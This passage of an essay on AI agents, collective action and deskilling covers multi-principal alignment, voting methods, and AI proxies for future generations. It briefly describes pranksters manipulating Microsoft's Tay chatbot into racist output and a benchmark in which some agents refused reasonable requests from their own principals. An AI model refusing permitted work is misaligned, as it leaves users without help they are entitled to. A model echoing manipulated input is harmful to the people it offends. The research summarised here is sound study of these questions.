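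Agents may also bargain by different norms than people do. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), agents based on GPT-4o earned about as much as people did. People tended to keep their offers within what seemed fair, while the language models made concessions to get their proposals accepted. If people leave negotiating to agents, they may get similar results but lose some of their shared sense of what a fair offer is.

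The loss could be more serious for self-government. Alexis de Tocqueville wrote in the 1830s that town meetings do for liberty what primary schools do for science, because they teach people to use it. Krier's instant coalitions would spare residents the meetings that unions and associations now depend on. Each resident would save several evenings a year and lose almost nothing, as long as enough neighbours still knew how to run a meeting or challenge a budget. But if everyone sent an agent, nobody would learn these skills, and agents would have created the kind of collective deskilling trap they were supposed to help people escape.

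Politicians could lose their skills too. In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud predicted they would gradually become conduits for AI advice. He expects this to make them more effective in the short run, and voters may well feel better represented. This becomes a problem if politicians can no longer tell when the advice is wrong.

Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, points out that agents' deals will also create rules that nobody voted for, such as customary prices or ways of shortlisting job applications. People will never see most of these exchanges. He asks whether someone harmed by the combined effect of many deals could reach anyone with the authority to put it right. A right of appeal would help, but people would still need to understand the deals well enough to know when to use it.

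The best reply to these worries is that agents can coach people. Most people negotiate a salary or a house purchase only a few times in their lives, so they have little skill to lose and could learn a lot. An agent could play a stubborn employer ten times in one evening and explain after each attempt what the user conceded. The students who kept most of what they had learned with AI had used it to explain ideas rather than to write their essays, and this kind of coaching is closer to explaining ideas. An agent could also ask its user to choose a deal before it recommends one, so that the user forms their own judgement first.

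But being coached takes time, and people delegate to save time. A residents' association could share the burden by choosing a few members by lot each year to negotiate its most important agreement themselves, with agents as coaches. Within ten years, dozens of residents would have done it at least once, without everyone having to spend time on it every year.

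## Can one AI system serve many people at once?

In the examples so far, each agent has worked for one principal. The 100 firms could instead hand their training decisions to a single AI system that works for all of them. A programme costs one firm 10 a year but brings the 100 firms 30 in total, so a system that added up everyone's gains and losses would keep every programme open. Each firm would net 20 a year without having to negotiate. Multi-principal alignment means designing an AI system to serve several principals whose interests or beliefs differ. The hard parts are deciding how much each principal should count and getting them to use the system at all.

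### Sharing control

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) labels delegation to AI by the number of people and then the number of AI systems. One person with one assistant is single/single delegation, and Krier's society of advocates is multi/multi. A group that shares one system is multi/single.

"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" says that much of the safety research up to 2020 concerned one person with one system, and argues that this arrangement is unlikely to last. Once a powerful system works, outsiders want a share of control, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators also have a reason to sell copies, and rivals have a reason to build their own. If several parties could easily share control of one system, they would feel less pressure to race to build separate ones.

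Sharing also has drawbacks. Critch and Krueger point out that institutions can fail together when they depend on one another, and that members of a group can stop questioning what the group believes. The 100 firms would face both dangers. If a shared system wrongly concluded that a programme was worth only 0.05 to each firm, it would close all 100 programmes in the same year, and a generation later no firm would have staff who could show that this had been a mistake.

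### Who sets the weights

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe a shared system's task as choosing the action with the highest value of

*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

within fixed rules about authority and privacy. Here *U*₁ measures how well the action suits the first principal, and *w*₁ is the weight that principal gets. Somebody outside the system has to set the weights.

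The choice of weights determines which firms train. Suppose the firms' weights add up to 1. Each programme is worth 0.3 to every firm, so it adds 0.3 to the weighted total, while its cost subtracts 10 times the weight of the firm that runs it. The system therefore keeps a programme open only if the weight of the firm running it is below 3%. With equal weights, each firm has 1% and all of them train. But if one firm bargained its weight up to 4%, the system would close that firm's programme and keep the other 99 open. The favoured firm would net 29.7, the same as if it had stayed out of a contract that the others signed.

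Current models are not very good at serving several people at once, even when the weights are agreed. Yang and colleagues tested 26 language models on following conflicting instructions from people of different rank, guarding private information and scheduling meetings. The models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users' goals conflicted, and they revealed more private information as conversations went on. One likely reason is that developers train models on conversations with a single user, so the models have no built-in way to tell several users apart. Newer models may do better. The researchers fixed the priorities in advance, so they tested whether models can apply given weights without examining which weights would be fair.

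### Learning what each principal wants

A shared system also needs information on what training is worth to each firm. In an assistance game, one person knows what they want, and an AI system infers it from what they do. The person has no reason to mislead the system because it is designed only to help them.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when one system serves several people. The system tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs, but each person cares only about their own, so a person can gain by exaggerating their preferences. For one common type of learning method, the paper shows that a computer can quickly calculate the exaggeration that would benefit a person most. It also gives the real example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. In 2016, pranksters needed less than a day to get Tay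 to make racist remarks, partly by sending it extremely racist messages.

A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard limits what a better design can do. If a method for making group decisions makes honesty each person's best choice, whatever the others do, it must allow only two possible outcomes, let one person choose, or pick at random between methods of these kinds.

Fickinger and colleagues get round the theorem by using the fact that people's actions often matter to them for other reasons. A doctor who shows the system how she treats patients also has to live with the results. In their model, each person maximises

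β × (payoff from their own work) + (payoff from what the system then does),

where β is the importance of their own work relative to the system's. If payoffs are whole numbers no higher than *M*, honesty is always best when β is greater than *M*, because a false demonstration then costs more than it could gain. Smaller values of β also help. In a vote among three people with three options, a third of possible preferences give a voter a chance to gain by lying when β is 0, but only a ninth do when β is 1.

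The 100 firms could use the same idea. A shared system could infer the value of training from what firms pay for experienced staff, rather than from whether they train, since each firm acting alone closes its programme. To appear indifferent to skill, a firm would have to leave vacancies unfilled. If that cost the firm 12 a year, it wouldn't be worth doing to escape a programme that costs it a net 9.7.

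This method works less well as AI takes over more of the work. A firm that can replace experienced staff with AI loses little by leaving vacancies unfilled, so its hiring becomes weak evidence of what it values. A group that wants honest information about its members should therefore collect it before they rely heavily on AI.

### When principals expect different things

People in a deskilling trap may want the same things but disagree about what will happen. One may expect lost skills to return easily, while another expects them to be gone for good. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) show that a shared system that gives each person's interests a fixed weight then misses bets that both people would expect to gain from because their beliefs differ.

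Suppose two hospitals share a system that will decide how to divide a joint budget. Each values half the budget at 20 and all of it at 30. Before the system decides, a few doctors who have relied on AI for a year will spend a month relearning to read scans without it and then take a test. Hospital A expects skills to return easily and is 90% sure that each doctor will pass, while Hospital B is 90% sure that each will fail.

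An equal split would give each hospital 20. But if the first doctor's result decided who got the whole budget, each hospital would expect 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both would prefer the bet. An efficient system builds such bets into its weights. After each result, it multiplies each hospital's weight by the probability that hospital had given the result, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

| Results so far | Weight of A | Weight of B | What the system does with the budget |
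|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | Splits it |
| One fail | 10% | 90% | Gives it all to B |
| One fail, one pass | 50% | 50% | Splits it |
| Two fails | 1.2% | 98.8% | Gives it all to B |

Critch and Russell prove that every efficient policy shifts weight towards whichever principal predicts better. A policy is efficient if no other policy would look better to one principal without looking worse to another, when each judges by its own beliefs. If the principals have the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed, as the economist John Harsanyi had already shown. Critch found the result while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose *New paper* (2017) announced an early version under the name negotiable reinforcement learning.

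The side that loses the bet may regret it. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell built a small system that moved across a grid containing a goal for each of two principals. The first principal was certain that every move would succeed, while the second expected one in five to fail. When moves always succeeded, the system set off towards the second principal's goal but turned towards the first principal's after eight successes in a row. When moves could fail, the first move failed, and the first principal's weight fell permanently to zero. In each case, the loser's expected reward dropped sharply once the system began to favour the other principal. Desai and colleagues note that a principal in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating, so the hospitals would need to make the arrangement binding before the first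 test.

The hospitals might also interfere with the test. Hospital B gains if the doctors fail, so if it runs the retraining, it has a reason to run it badly. Critch and Russell leave for future work the case where principals can still influence events.

Changes in the weights could also close some of the 100 firms' training programmes. Suppose all the firms start with equal weights and agree that a programme is worth 0.3 to each of them. Twenty firms are 90% sure that a test will show that lost skills don't return, and the other 80 are 90% sure of the opposite. If the 20 are right, each of their weights rises to about 3.5%, which is above the 3% limit. The system would then close the programmes of the 20 firms that best understood why training mattered, while the other 80 continued theirs. Settling the bet in money instead of weights would avoid this.

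### Voting on what the system should do

Another approach treats the principals as voters. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of turning many people's preferences into one decision. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that AI developers should use this theory because they already combine people's preferences without saying how.

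In a common training method, people choose the better of two answers, and the developer trains a model on their choices to predict how well an answer will score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under ideal conditions, this ranks answers by a voting method called the Borda count, in which an answer's score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The method therefore favours compromises that few people dislike over answers that a narrow majority prefers.

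Economists have known since the 1950s that no method of combining people's preferences is perfect. Kenneth Arrow studied methods that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. He proved that if a method works for any set of rankings, puts A above B whenever everyone does, and decides between A and B only by how people rank those two, then it makes one person a dictator, whose preferences the group always follows. The usual response is to drop the third condition, so that opinions about another option can affect the choice between A and B.

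This leaves many methods to choose from, and they can produce different winners. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and three well-known voting methods each pick a different winner. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that settles such cycles with a weighted lottery, chosen so that no other option or lottery would beat it on average in a majority vote. In this example, it would pick A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11.

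Voters can also gain by misreporting their views, though some voting methods make this harder. Suppose two people rate a proposal 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. If the system uses the average, the third person can lower the result from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. If it uses the median, the result is 6 either way. Conitzer and colleagues point out that nobody can move a median closer to their honest rating by misreporting.

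The 100 identical firms can still vote to train despite these theorems. If the only options are that all of them train or none do, each firm does best to vote honestly, and all 100 choose training. Voting is harder to rely on when some members care far more than others. Suppose 49 firms would each gain 45 a year from universal training and 51 would each lose 5. A majority would vote against it, although the 100 firms together would gain 1,950 a year.

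A system therefore needs to know how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues report that it's impossible to tell a group that doesn't care from a group split between strong opposing views with only one comparison per person, but that two per person are enough under mild conditions. Whoever runs the system would still have to decide whether to maximise the total gain or give extra weight to the members who do worst.

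### Statements a group can agree on

An AI system can also help people decide together without deciding for them. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in *Science* in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings to hold a simulated election and shows the group the winning statement. Members then criticise the statement, and the system revises it in response.

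More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. When they compared the system's statements with those written by human mediators, they preferred the system's 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants rather than professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system would outperform an experienced negotiator. Groups also tended to agree more after the process than before it.

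Halpern and colleagues place the system in a wider field that includes generative social choice, in which AI writes a short list of statements that together represent the whole group. Such a list could help a profession whose members disagree about which skills to keep, because it would include minority views that a single compromise would leave out.

A group statement has the same limits as any other non-binding communication. It could help firms that share a college, but not firms that each run their own programme.

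Deskilling also depends on how much such systems leave for people to do. Critch and Krueger warn that if AI finds plans that everyone can accept, people will have less reason to settle their disagreements, and their beliefs may become less accurate. The Habermas Machine avoids some of this, since people still write their own opinions and criticise the drafts. Conitzer and colleagues describe systems that would simulate people's votes each time a user asked a question, which would take much less effort from people than the Habermas Machine does but also give them much less practice.

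### Law, provider and user

Krier wants an agent to answer to one user rather than many, but he doesn't think it should obey that user in everything. He compares the limits on an agent to nested Russian dolls. The outermost is the law, so no agent may help its user commit fraud. Next come the provider's rules, which users can escape by switching providers. Within those limits, the agent is the user's advocate. Krier expects competition between providers to make agents more loyal to their users.

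This arrangement would not keep the 100 firms training people. Closing a training programme is legal, and a provider whose agents refused to recommend it would lose customers to one whose agents were willing to. Each firm therefore decides for itself whether to keep training, unless the law requires it.

The rules that AI companies publish for their models are similar. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude distinguishes Claude's principals from other people it deals with. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but should not represent its interests. In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec ranked OpenAI's instructions first, then developers', then users'. By default, it gave no authority to instructions in documents or in the output of other software. Both companies also tell their models not to help users cause serious harm to others. But when one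 firm closes its programme, each of the others loses only 0.3, so an agent following either set of rules could still advise a firm to close its programme.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists developers, deploying organisations, operators and users as parties that may all have a claim on what an agent does. It describes their order of priority as partly a question of governance. It does not list other firms in the same industry.

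Commercial demand also favours loyalty. Pine AI, for example, sells agents that handle phone disputes for customers. One of its employees, Li, co-wrote *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026), which tests whether agents protect their principals from the people they talk to. An agent selling a used car, for instance, should not tell a buyer that the owner would accept $12,000. Nine of the 13 models failed in less than a fifth of the tests. Three failed in more than half, mostly because they refused reasonable requests from their own principals. As developers fix such failures, loyal agents become more useful and a shared system faces stronger competition.

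### Why would a firm give up its loyal agent?

Critch and Russell recognise that people may adopt shared systems only if these are more attractive than individual ones. They suggest an office assistant for a whole team, household robots that answer to a family, and a security system that several companies own together. In each example, the owners already have a reason to work together. The 100 firms, however, are competitors, and each would like to keep its own loyal agent while the others use the shared system.

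The system can count only its members' gains, so firms would have the same reason to leave it as to stay out of a voluntary contract, and membership would again shrink to 34. Firms would then face the same collective action problem in choosing an AI system as in choosing whether to train.

A dissatisfied group could also leave together. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split into two parties. Splitting up is a problem for a shared training system, because a group that leaves can still hire the people the system trains.

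Firms might stay if members received something valuable that outsiders couldn't get. Suppose members share an archive of cases in which AI made mistakes, and access is worth 12 a year. A member then nets 32, while a firm that leaves nets 29.7. Joining is the dominant strategy, since a firm gains at least 2.3 by joining even if few others do. But the benefit has to exceed 9.7 a year, and it would shrink if an AI company started selling a similar archive to everyone.

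More firms might also join a system with narrower powers. They could let it decide only how many juniors each of them trains, and keep loyal agents for pricing, hiring and everything else. This would reduce the risk of joining, though a firm would still gain 9.7 by staying out. Competition authorities might also object less to a system that has no access to the firms' prices. The loyal agents would still try to influence the shared system, for example by understating a firm's need for trained staff. Trivedi and colleagues argue that people, institutions and other algorithms always adapt to a new AI system in this way, so the firms would have to keep revising how the shared system collects its information.

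Critch and Krueger suggest that institutions that worry about each other's use of AI could exchange some control over it. For example, two hospitals might each hold the switch that turns off the other's AI during practice hours. Sharing control is much harder among 100 firms. If each firm could stop a shared system on its own, and had a 1% chance of doing so in any year, the system would stop in about 63% of years. If stopping it required every firm's consent, a single firm could keep a faulty system running.

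The most reliable way to get every firm to take part is for a body with authority over all of them to require it. The state Kulveit argues for, which aims to empower its citizens, would be one such body, but a smaller one could be enough. A medical regulator, for example, could use a shared system to set its practice requirements. The regulator would have to set the weights, and hospitals would lobby for favourable ones. It could also give weight to trainees and patients, who have no say in a contract between firms, and perhaps to patients not yet born.

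## Who bargains for people not yet born?

Even when bargaining among the living works perfectly, the 100 firms may agree to stop training if most of the benefit goes to people not yet born, who can't bargain for it. A regulator can give weight to these future patients, but it has to guess what they would say.

### A deal that suits everyone present

Each training programme still costs 10 a year and yields 30. This time, only 5 of the 30 goes to today's 100 firms (0.05 each). The other 25 goes to a later generation of firms, because today's juniors will teach the people those firms employ.

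| Result of one year's training | Nobody trains | All train | All train, and later firms pay 6 per programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of today's firms | 0 | −5 | 1 |
| Later firms together | 0 | 2,500 | 1,900 |
| Everyone together | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

If all 100 of today's firms ran training programmes, each firm would lose 5, so their agents agree unanimously to close the programmes. Yet each programme would have produced 20 more than it cost, counting the gains to later firms. If later firms paid today's firms 6 per programme, both generations would be better off than with no training. Today's firms would still need a contract among themselves, because a firm acting alone would get back only 6.05 for a programme that costs 10. Their agents could arrange that contract, but they could not arrange the payment from later firms.

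Today's firms also inherited skilled staff from earlier ones. If every generation trains, each firm after the first generation nets 20, because it receives 25 from its predecessors and 5 from its own generation, and spends 10. If a generation inherits these benefits and then stops training, each of its firms nets 25. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner calls this kind of problem the pure intergenerational problem. *Why we need future generations* explains that it is often thought harder than a problem among contemporaries because later people can't penalise those who lived before them.

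Several obstacles prevent the payment. Future firms don't exist yet, so they can't make an offer, pay today or sign a promise to pay later. Nobody knows how much they will want skilled staff. And if the skill disappears, people who grow up without it may not want it back.

Rangel (2003), in *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods*, describes what would happen without the first two obstacles. If children could sign binding contracts with their parents, they would promise to repay the cost of worthwhile investments in the children, and even selfish parents would then invest. Rangel calls this an intergenerational form of the Coase theorem. The generations would have to bargain face to face, which is impossible for people whose lives don't overlap.

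### Small losses and future losses

Suppose the benefit of 25 per programme went to a million living patients instead of later firms. If one unit is £1,000, the 100 programmes would be worth £2.50 a year to each patient, and 60p from each would cover the payment of 6 per programme. AI agents could collect such small sums. Some patients might refuse to pay, but the agents could at least ask all of them.

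Now suppose the whole loss of 25 fell on a single hospital that will open in 2060. If the hospital existed today, it could easily bargain over a loss this concentrated. Since it doesn't, making negotiation easier doesn't help. Agents can therefore do a lot about losses spread thinly over many living people, but they can't get consent from people who don't exist yet.

Experiments don't always separate the effect of delaying benefits from the effect of spreading them over more people. *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues, 2013) found that every group playing a game about preventing climate change missed its collective target when the benefits were to arrive over several decades. But those benefits were also spread over far more people, so the result doesn't show how much of the failure was due to the delay. Discounting within the players'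 own generation had a weaker effect.

### What parents and shareholders already do

So far, today's firms have cared nothing for the later generation. Suppose they instead value its benefits at a fraction *d* of their own. Training is then worthwhile for them jointly if

5 + 25*d* > 10,

so *d* has to exceed only 0.2.

Share prices can make firms care this much. A company's owners can sell their shares for more if buyers expect higher profits later, and Rangel argues that this typically leads companies to invest well for the future. A firm that discounts the future by 5% a year values a benefit 33 years away at a fifth of its size. If the same 100 firms survived and received the whole 25, they would support an agreement whose benefits arrived in less than 33 years. At a discount rate of 10%, the limit would be about 17 years. If half of the 25 went to patients or to firms not yet founded,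 the limit at 5% would fall to 19 years, because today's shareholders own no part of those gains.

Rangel also considers a country club whose members can sell their membership. They have a reason to look after the golf course, because a better course raises the price of a membership. A law firm whose new partners pay to join has a similar reason to train people well. But Rangel's argument assumes that one club's investments don't benefit another, whereas a law firm's training can benefit a competitor if its lawyers leave.

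Parents also have a stake in the future through their children. A radiologist may want her daughter to have good doctors in 2060, but almost all the benefit of the programme at her own hospital will go to other people's children. She therefore needs an agreement with other parents, which AI agents can help arrange because those parents are alive now. Each parent has a small stake in preventing a future loss, but together these stakes cover only part of it, and they cover less the further ahead the loss falls. Parents may also want things for their children that the children won't want themselves. People in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues have no such ties to later cohorts.

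These links don't end the trap by themselves. If today's firms valued later benefits in full, each programme would again be worth 0.3 to each firm, and closing its own programme would still be each firm's dominant strategy. But an agreement to train would then benefit the firms negotiating it, so their agents would have a reason to seek one.

### Payment through a chain of generations

People not yet born can also pay indirectly for investments that benefit them. In Rangel's model, the middle-aged decide each period how much to invest in later generations and how much to spend on the old. If they decided only how much to invest, selfish people would invest nothing. When they also decide how much to spend on the old, they may invest the efficient amount, because each generation can refuse to support old people who failed to invest when they were middle-aged.

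Suppose supporting a retired colleague costs a doctor 20 in mid-career, and the same support is worth 30 to her when she retires. She gains 10, so she would train juniors at a loss of 5 if her pension depended on it. Each generation of doctors pays for the retirement of the one that trained it. *The Climate-Pension Deal* examines this kind of arrangement for climate policy, where the net benefits arrive only after the first generation has died.

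This arrangement can preserve the wrong skills. In Rangel's model, the return on an investment has no effect on whether the chain can sustain it, so doctors whose pensions depend on teaching a skill might keep teaching it after AI has made it worthless. Compulsory pensions can also weaken the incentive to teach, since a doctor who will be paid regardless has less to lose by not training anyone.

Cooperation between generations can also break down if people can see only what the last few generations did, according to a proof Rangel cites for games of this type. AI agents could help by keeping reliable records of who trained whom, which is probably easier than working out what people in 2100 will want.

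### Borrowing from the people who benefit

A government could borrow the payment of 6 per programme and leave later taxpayers to repay it. The philosopher Corvino discusses climate bonds and a world climate bank, which would similarly use borrowing to pay for cutting emissions.

Rangel explains why the power to make later people pay isn't enough. If today's firms receive 6 per programme, each nets 1 if it trains and 6 if it doesn't. Selfish firms would therefore borrow without investing, leaving later people with the debt and without the skills.

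The government could release the money only after juniors had passed a test without AI. But the firms would want it to drop this condition, and a government facing an election might agree. Someone who doesn't gain by waiving the condition needs to control it.

### What will later people want?

Later firms may have AI so good that they don't need the skill. Suppose the benefit of 25 arises only with probability *p*. Training is then worth more than it costs on average if 5 + 25*p* exceeds 10, so a 20% chance that the skill will still matter is enough to break even. Unnecessary training is also the easier mistake to correct, because a firm can close a programme next year but may be unable to reopen one after its mentors have retired.

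Good forecasts of technology would not settle the matter, because people today may judge the future by their own values. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Representing future generations in the political process* suggests, as one possible explanation for political neglect of the future, that people care about long-term outcomes but don't defer to what future generations will want. Setälä (2024) points out in *The Politics of Non‐Existence* that later generations will also disagree among themselves. Some people in 2070 may want doctors who can work without AI, while others may prefer lower health costs.

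Losing a skill can also change what people want. If doctors stop learning to diagnose without AI, their successors may say they don't miss it, whereas if doctors keep learning, their successors may say they would hate to lose it. Each choice would shape people who approve of it, so a trustee who simply tried to satisfy future wishes could justify either. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wishes that adjust to what is available. Kulveit similarly criticizes almost all purely economic remedies for gradual disempowerment for ignoring where human preferences come from.

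Still, people who don't miss a lost skill may be right not to, as engineers are with the slide rule. A trustee therefore needs a standard that doesn't depend on later approval. One possible standard is whether later people could still change their minds. They can give up a skill they inherit, but they may find nobody to teach them one that wasn't passed on. This standard supports keeping enough practitioners to teach each skill that people need to run, check or redirect important systems, but not training everyone in everything.

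### Would they be the same people?

Another difficulty is what philosophers call the non-identity problem. A person comes from one particular egg and sperm, so even a short delay in conception would have produced a different person. Closing 100 training programmes would change where many young people live and whom they meet, and so which children they have. After enough generations, everyone alive might be someone who would not have been born if the programmes had stayed open.

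The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* illustrates the consequence with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A community uses up its natural resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. The people who live in the worse period still have lives worth living, and they would never have existed if the community had conserved its resources, so the community has made none of them worse off. If a choice can be wrong only when it is bad for someone, this one wasn't wrong, a conclusion most people find very hard to believe.

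The problem affects bargaining because a deal is supposed to leave each party better off than they would have been without it. Someone born in 2150 might not have existed without the deal, which would leave nothing to compare their life with. The claim that a payment of 6 would benefit both generations is therefore true of whichever firms exist later, but it may not be true of any particular person who works in them.

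In practice, this matters less for the loss of skills than for harms in the distant future. A five-year-old today will be 40 in 35 years, and can complain in the ordinary way if nobody can treat her without AI. Some choices also have large effects without changing who is born. In Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills people who would have existed anyway. An inspector might do similar harm by skipping a test of whether a power grid's staff could run it by hand.

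For choices that do change who is born, one answer is to compare how well people live, whoever they are. A well-known objection to adding up everyone's well-being is that it can rank an enormous population with lives barely worth living above a smaller, happier one. That objection has little force here, because a decision about training juniors isn't mainly about how many people will exist.

The philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy offers another answer in *Democracy and Future Generations* (Blog of the APA, 2025), which is that rights could belong to future people as a class rather than to particular individuals. A trustee could then act for whoever needs a doctor in 2150 without knowing who that will be. English courts already do something similar when they approve a change to a family trust on behalf of beneficiaries not yet born.

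### Voting with later groups in mind

People in experiments often give up money for later strangers, but whether they do depends heavily on how they decide. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) passed a pool of 100 units down a line of groups of five. Each person could take up to 20 units. If a group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing.

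When people chose individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10 units. Even so, of the 18 pools in games that continued to a second group, only 4 were refilled for that group, and none was left for a fourth. In another set of games, each group voted and everyone took the median amount, and all 20 pools survived.

Voting helps because only a majority has to choose a fair share. If each of five people has a 68% chance of doing so, all five will about 15% of the time, but at least three will 81% of the time. Voting also made people more generous, raising the proportion who chose 10 or fewer to 88%. Some people seem willing to hold back only if the others have to as well.

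Voting was much less effective when it bound only three of the five members. In simulations that recombined the participants' decisions, 1.5% of pools lasted 15 generations under this rule, compared with 84% when the vote bound everyone. A training pledge that binds only its signers has a similar weakness.

*Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) repeated the game with 415 people online and a limit of 40 units. Some participants knew only that the limit was between 30 and 50. This uncertainty makes the game more like deskilling, since nobody knows how many experts a profession can lose and still recover.

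| Groups that left a full pool | Limit known | Only a range known |
|---|---|---|
| Each person chose alone | 16.7% | 23.1% |
| The group voted | 87.5% | 84.6% |

Hauser worked on both studies, so the second isn't an independent replication. The stakes were also low, as someone who took 8 units instead of 20 gave up 60 cents.

A vote among the 100 firms would still close every programme, because each firm would lose 5 by keeping them all open. Voting helped in the experiments because most participants cared about the next group. An AI representative told to earn as much as possible for such a participant would have voted to take 20 units, against her wishes. Agents therefore need to ask their principals how much they care about future generations. Balmford and colleagues also mention research in which democracy reduced cooperation because voters elected representatives to decide for them.

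### A seat for an imaginary generation

In an experiment in Japan with 180 students from Kochi University of Technology, groups of three chose between sharing 3,600 yen and sharing 2,700 yen. Taking the larger sum reduced both amounts by 900 yen for the next group. In some sequences of groups, the researchers told one member of each group to negotiate on behalf of the groups that would follow.

Seven of 25 groups without such a delegate (28%) chose the smaller, sustainable sum, compared with 21 of 35 groups with one (60%). Besides adding a vote, the delegates changed their colleagues' minds. In groups with a delegate, 54% of the other members ended up favouring the sustainable choice, compared with 28% of members in groups without one. However, about 30% of the delegates favoured the larger sum, of which they would receive a share.

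The 60 groups belonged to only 12 sequences, and each group could see what earlier groups in its sequence had chosen, so the evidence is weaker than 60 independent groups would provide. Later experiments in this line of research, called Future Design, have also found that people assigned this role take more account of future generations. None of these experiments shows that an AI delegate would be as persuasive as a fellow student.

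### An AI that speaks for the unborn

Scheuermann and Aristidou (2024), in *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?*, suggest that AI could give future people a voice in decisions. They separate the right to speak from the right to decide. An AI with only the right to speak could advise a hospital board on the likely effects of ending a training scheme. If it also had the right to decide, it could propose alternatives and vote. They see serious ethical difficulties in letting AI decide, and want people with relevant expertise to check what it says and choose which rights it gets.

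There is some evidence that an AI voice can be useful in discussion. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tested a tool that listened to a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability and generated comments from the viewpoint of absent groups. Participants and facilitators said that it raised perspectives they hadn't considered, but that its comments were sometimes too general. They also worried that people might come to rely on AI for the skill of imagining other people's views.

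Unlike the AI representatives considered so far, an AI proxy for the unborn cannot question the people it represents. *Habermolt* (2026) tested a public platform where AI agents deliberate for people, with each agent starting from a living person's views. A proxy for people in 2100 has to start from somebody else's assumptions about them.

Simulating the views of living people is already unreliable. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used survey data from a South Korean public deliberation about two nuclear reactors. It concludes that its results are a reason not to let simulated participants stand in for the public in policy decisions. Researchers can compare simulated Koreans with real ones, but no such comparison is possible for people not yet born.

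Whoever instructs the proxy could therefore use it for their own purposes. The 100 firms would like it to say that later firms won't need skilled staff. An AI company might want the same answer, while a professional association might exaggerate the need for its members. González-Ricoy reports that the philosopher Anja Karnein has a similar worry about human representatives, who may use future people to promote their own agenda because future people can't contradict them.

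Byskov and Hyams, in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, propose a test of "hypothetical acceptance" for anyone who claims to represent future people: whether future people could reasonably be expected to accept them. Nobody can carry out this test directly, but a public body could partly substitute for it by commissioning several proxies from organisations with different interests, publishing their instructions and asking each to explain where it disagrees with the others. It could also score their forecasts of how many skilled staff employers will want in five years. A bad record would be a reason to replace a proxy, though a good record over five years would not prove that it was right about the next fifty.

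Young people could help check the proxies for those not yet born. González-Ricoy notes that young people may be able to represent later generations because the two groups share some interests. A trainee radiologist who is 25 today may still be working in 2065, and unlike the unborn, she can object when a proxy misrepresents her.

Even accurate representation may not change the decision. Mills and Sætra, in *Algorithms in the room*, distinguish groups that decision-makers overlook from groups whose interests they oppose. An AI that speaks for a group can help the first kind much more than the second. The 100 firms already know what later firms would gain, but each would lose 5 by providing it. Setälä similarly thinks that inclusive discussion is better at correcting mistaken ideas about future interests than at making people act on those interests.

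### Guardians with legal power

The proxy would have more influence if the law gave it control over something the firms wanted. Suppose no firm could close a training programme without the consent of a trustee for later generations. Today's firms would gain 500 a year in total by closing all the programmes, so they would offer the trustee at most that much for permission. Later firms would lose 2,500, so a faithful trustee would refuse, and the programmes would stay open without later generations having to pay. In Coase's terms, later generations' inability to pay is an obstacle only because today's firms start with the right to close the programmes.

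The trustee could also split the cost more fairly by agreeing to a debt of 6 per programme and releasing the money only when juniors passed their tests. Each of today's firms would then net 1 instead of losing 5, and later firms would still gain 19 per programme, ignoring interest. Borrowing would be safer for later people because somebody acting for them would control the money. But if the trustee greatly overestimated the value of the skill, both generations could pay for training that nobody needed.

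Real guardians usually have much less power. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but can't overrule them. According to the Stimson Center's *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity*, Finland's government prepares a regular report on the future for parliament, and nearly half of all written constitutions address the long-term well-being of future generations. Yet *Protecting Future People's Future* (2024) describes present generations' promises to future ones as unfulfilled.

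A guardian with real power may also not last, because living people can abolish the post. Israel's parliament created a Commissioner for Future Generations in 2001, with the right to comment on bills and to ask for time to do so. When the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, parliament didn't appoint another.

Constitutional limits are harder to remove. In 2021, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that its climate law was partly unconstitutional because it left too much of the cut in emissions until after 2030. The successful complaints came from living people, many of them young, so the court didn't have to decide what the unborn would have said. Trainees might be able to bring a similar case over skills if a constitution protected citizens' ability to run essential services.

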